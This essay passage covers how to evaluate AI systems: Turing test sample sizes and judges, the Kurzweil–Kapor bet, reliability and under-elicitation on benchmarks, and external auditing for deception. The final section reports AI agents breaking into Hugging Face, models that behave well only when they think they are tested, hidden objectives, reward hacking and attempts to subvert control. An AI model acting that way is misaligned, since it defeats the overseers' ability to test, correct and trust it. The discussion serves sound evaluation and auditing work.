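| Is a machine that really wins 50% of games at least above 45%? | About 780 |

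The last row concerns the rule for passing. If a machine passes whenever its win rate is not significantly below 50%, a small study makes passing easier. A machine whose true win rate is 40% would pass about 70% of the time in a study of 50 games, but only about 20% of the time in a study of 200. A better rule sets a margin in advance, such as five points, and requires evidence that the win rate is above 45%.

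Turing's own standard compares the machine's games with games between a man and a woman, so the second set of games adds its own sampling error. With 37 games of each kind, Temtsin and colleagues could reliably detect only a difference of about 33 percentage points. That was enough to show that GPT-4-Turbo fell short of the standard, but it would not be enough to judge a machine close to it. Their 74 games also required 185 people. Each game against a machine needs two people, so 540 such games would need 1,080 people if nobody played twice.

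Using the same judges repeatedly means recruiting fewer people, but each game provides less information. If each judge plays four games and each judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.1, the evaluator needs 30% more games, or about 700 instead of 540. Earlier games may also affect later ones. Rahimov and colleagues point out that a judge who has identified one machine may expect the next to behave similarly, and so miss a machine that doesn't. Randomising the order spreads this effect evenly across the machines but doesn't remove it. One remedy is to analyse each judge's first game separately, though this leaves out most of the data.

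### Choosing and preparing judges

Evaluators can use untrained judges to estimate how often a machine would fool the public, but trained judges are better for finding out whether people can detect it at all. Practice with feedback seems to help, as it did for the middle-school students who chatted with bots. An evaluator could train a random half of the judges and test everyone on machines that did not appear in the training, since the trained judges may have learned only the habits of one model.

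Bonuses are cheap. At the rates that Rahimov and colleagues paid in their richer test, 540 games would cost at most $1,080 including bonuses, before any fees. But they caution that money may also attract people who guess strategically instead of trying. A short quiz on the rules also helps catch misunderstandings. Temtsin and colleagues had to discard 8 of their 84 games because participants had misunderstood their roles. Rahimov and colleagues required participants to pass a quiz, but some still tried to collect the money without doing the task properly.

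Some of the human witnesses should get the same advice the machine gets on how to seem human, to show how much of the machine's success came from that advice.

Judges should be free to ask hostile or bizarre questions, because a ban on such questions protects the machine, as it did at the 1991 Loebner Prize. But a machine may then fail for a reason unrelated to its ability, as GPT-3.5 did when its safeguards made it refuse a question. Evaluators can record what led judges to identify each machine and, where possible, also test a version without those safeguards.

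Letting judges continue until they are confident is a good way to get their best verdict, but a study of how time affects their verdicts needs sessions of fixed lengths.

Rahimov and colleagues would let both witnesses use the internet and other AI systems. They also suggest tasks such as building a website, with experts as the human witnesses. These tasks would make the test more relevant to capability, but access to AI would make it a worse test of humanlikeness. A human witness who pastes in a chatbot's answers will be hard to distinguish from a chatbot, so d′ will fall even if the machine has not become more humanlike.

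### Tests that last for hours

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which exclude people whose intelligence has been enhanced by a machine, whether through an implant or an external computer.

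Three judges each question one machine and three people by text, spending two hours with each. One round, which the rules call a trial, therefore takes 24 hours of interviews. The judges must not know the human witnesses personally or by reputation, and any witness may invent a life story. The machine has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four witnesses from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

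In two hours, a questioner can try things that five minutes don't allow, such as teaching the witness an invented game and seeing whether it can play. But three judges are very few. If the machine were a perfect imitation, so that the judges ranked the witnesses at random, and each judge labeled only the lowest-ranked witness a machine, the machine would meet both conditions in only 56% of trials. The rules require at least three trials in each session but don't specify how many the machine must pass. In a session of three trials, a perfect imitation would succeed 18% of the time if it had to pass all three and 92% of the time if it had to pass only one. A committee with one member from each side and one neutral member would have to settle this in the detailed rules.

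The bet is open until the end of 2029. The 2014 article reports that Kurzweil was unimpressed by Eugene Goostman and expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed. In October 2025, 525 forecasters answering a question by Barnett (2020) on the prediction site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass under the bet's rules before 2030.

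Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), sets stricter requirements for judges. They and the human witnesses must all have expert knowledge of how current AI systems fail and must try in good faith to expose the machine, in a test lasting at least two hours. In October 2025 the question was unresolved, and 175 forecasters estimated a date of May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. Both forecasts predate the advances of 2026.

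The pass mark is much more lenient than the test conditions. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human witnesses, which means just one witness if there are five. If the five seem equally human on average, a machine could pass with a d′ of about 1.15. Judges with that sensitivity would pick the human over the machine in 79% of side-by-side games, about as often as Jones and Bergen's interrogators picked people over ELIZA. A pass would still be impressive, because experts would have had hours to find faults, but they might still be able to tell the machine from a person.

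Long tests also make large samples very time-consuming. A study of 540 three-party games, with two witnesses per game and two hours for each witness, would require 2,160 hours of questioning. A few long interviews can reveal faults that short ones miss, but hundreds of shorter games are better for estimating how often people notice faults.

### Checking answers instead of impressions

Evaluators can often test claims about capability by comparing a system's answers with known correct ones instead of relying on a judge's impression. This prevents hurried graders from approving wrong answers. But a system that answers a question correctly once may still be unreliable.

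*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts came in families of four closely related questions. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and every question in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they failed because they were inconsistent rather than completely unable to do the tasks.

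Human judges can easily miss rare errors. If a model gets 97% of questions right and its mistakes are independent, a judge who asks four questions has only an 11% chance of seeing a mistake. The judge would need to ask 23 questions to have an even chance. Interrogators in five-minute three-party tests typically got about four replies from each witness, so they could learn very little about reliability. Someone who relies on the model for thousands of tasks, however, will see its mistakes regularly.

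Kelly and colleagues designed the exam to find weaknesses, so it does not measure how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. They started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and kept those where a failure would seem absurd. This makes failures more common than in a random sample. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. A single reliability figure would therefore mislead someone who wanted to use a model only for text.

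Known answers can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. Of 99 questions reviewed closely, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly could have scored as low as 84%. Having a second expert check the answers takes time, but it becomes more important as models improve, because errors in the answer key make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

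Finished work, such as a program that runs or an invoice that reaches the right customer, is usually closer to what users want than exam answers are. Evaluators should decide in advance what counts as success and have a person or a program inspect the result, since a user's satisfaction or a system's own report of success is weaker evidence. High scores on exam questions do not guarantee equally good results on such tasks. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. The benchmarks differ in task type and difficulty, so the scores do not measure how much worse the model is at practical work, but neither score could be used in place of the other.

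### When the test makes a system look worse

Evaluators can also underestimate a system by testing it without the instructions, tools or memory it needs, which researchers call *under-elicitation*. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, for example, a model explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without being told. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software used for every company's models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

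The standard score is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it is poor evidence that the model cannot do the remaining 37% of the test. Failures show that a system is unable to do something only if the evaluators seriously tried to help it succeed, whereas a few successes can show that it is able. Evaluators should therefore report what prompts, tools and time they tried. Letting developers supply their preferred setup would help, provided the final test uses new tasks. Otherwise the developers can choose whatever setup happens to do best on the test questions.

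The evaluation also needs to be fair to the people the machine is compared with. As with AMIE and the doctors, an evaluator can give both sides the same resources, to compare their skill, or give each side its usual resources, to compare the results a customer would get.

When a system is given a voice or a face, judges can fail it for something like flat intonation even if it is capable. That is fair if the machine is meant to pass for a person on the telephone, but it should not count against the machine's reasoning. To test competence, evaluators can tell judges that they are dealing with a machine and have them mark only its answers.

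### What auditors of deception should be able to examine

Deception is harder to test for than ability, because a deceptive model may answer correctly whenever it thinks it is being tested. Outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is far too narrow. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, cites the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tests on a final version could not have caught this behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development.

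Independent evaluators' access to AI companies' systems widened considerably during 2026. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot by the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices.

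OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements are narrower and differ in their aims:

- Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look at training, testing and internal use, and at whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable.
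- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It wants to know how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the arrangement falls short of the promise. Limited access can still be enough to answer a specific question. Transluce may not need to see everything at OpenAI to judge the quality of a set of tests, but its findings could not support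 a general claim that OpenAI's models are safe.

Wider access can change an auditor's conclusions. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used confidential data to review Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risk that AI could automate AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

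The public sees much less than the auditor. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence it had to leave out. Apollo negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. Readers then know how much they are taking on trust, although they still can't check the reasoning. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it would help if a second team examined the same material and reported separately.

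Access alone does not guarantee a good audit. In the AuditBench experiment, some extra tools made an AI auditor less successful. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' report that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and hold no shares in the company they assess.

A repeatable test would give randomly chosen teams different levels of access to the same models, some built with a hidden objective and some without one. The models without one are needed to measure false accusations. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and an auditor detects 58% of those but also accuses 10% of the others. Only 39% of the accusations would be correct. Building such models takes time, and a company would have to keep auditors from learning which ones have hidden objectives. But without these models, nobody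 can tell how much a clean report from the same auditors should reassure us about a real product.
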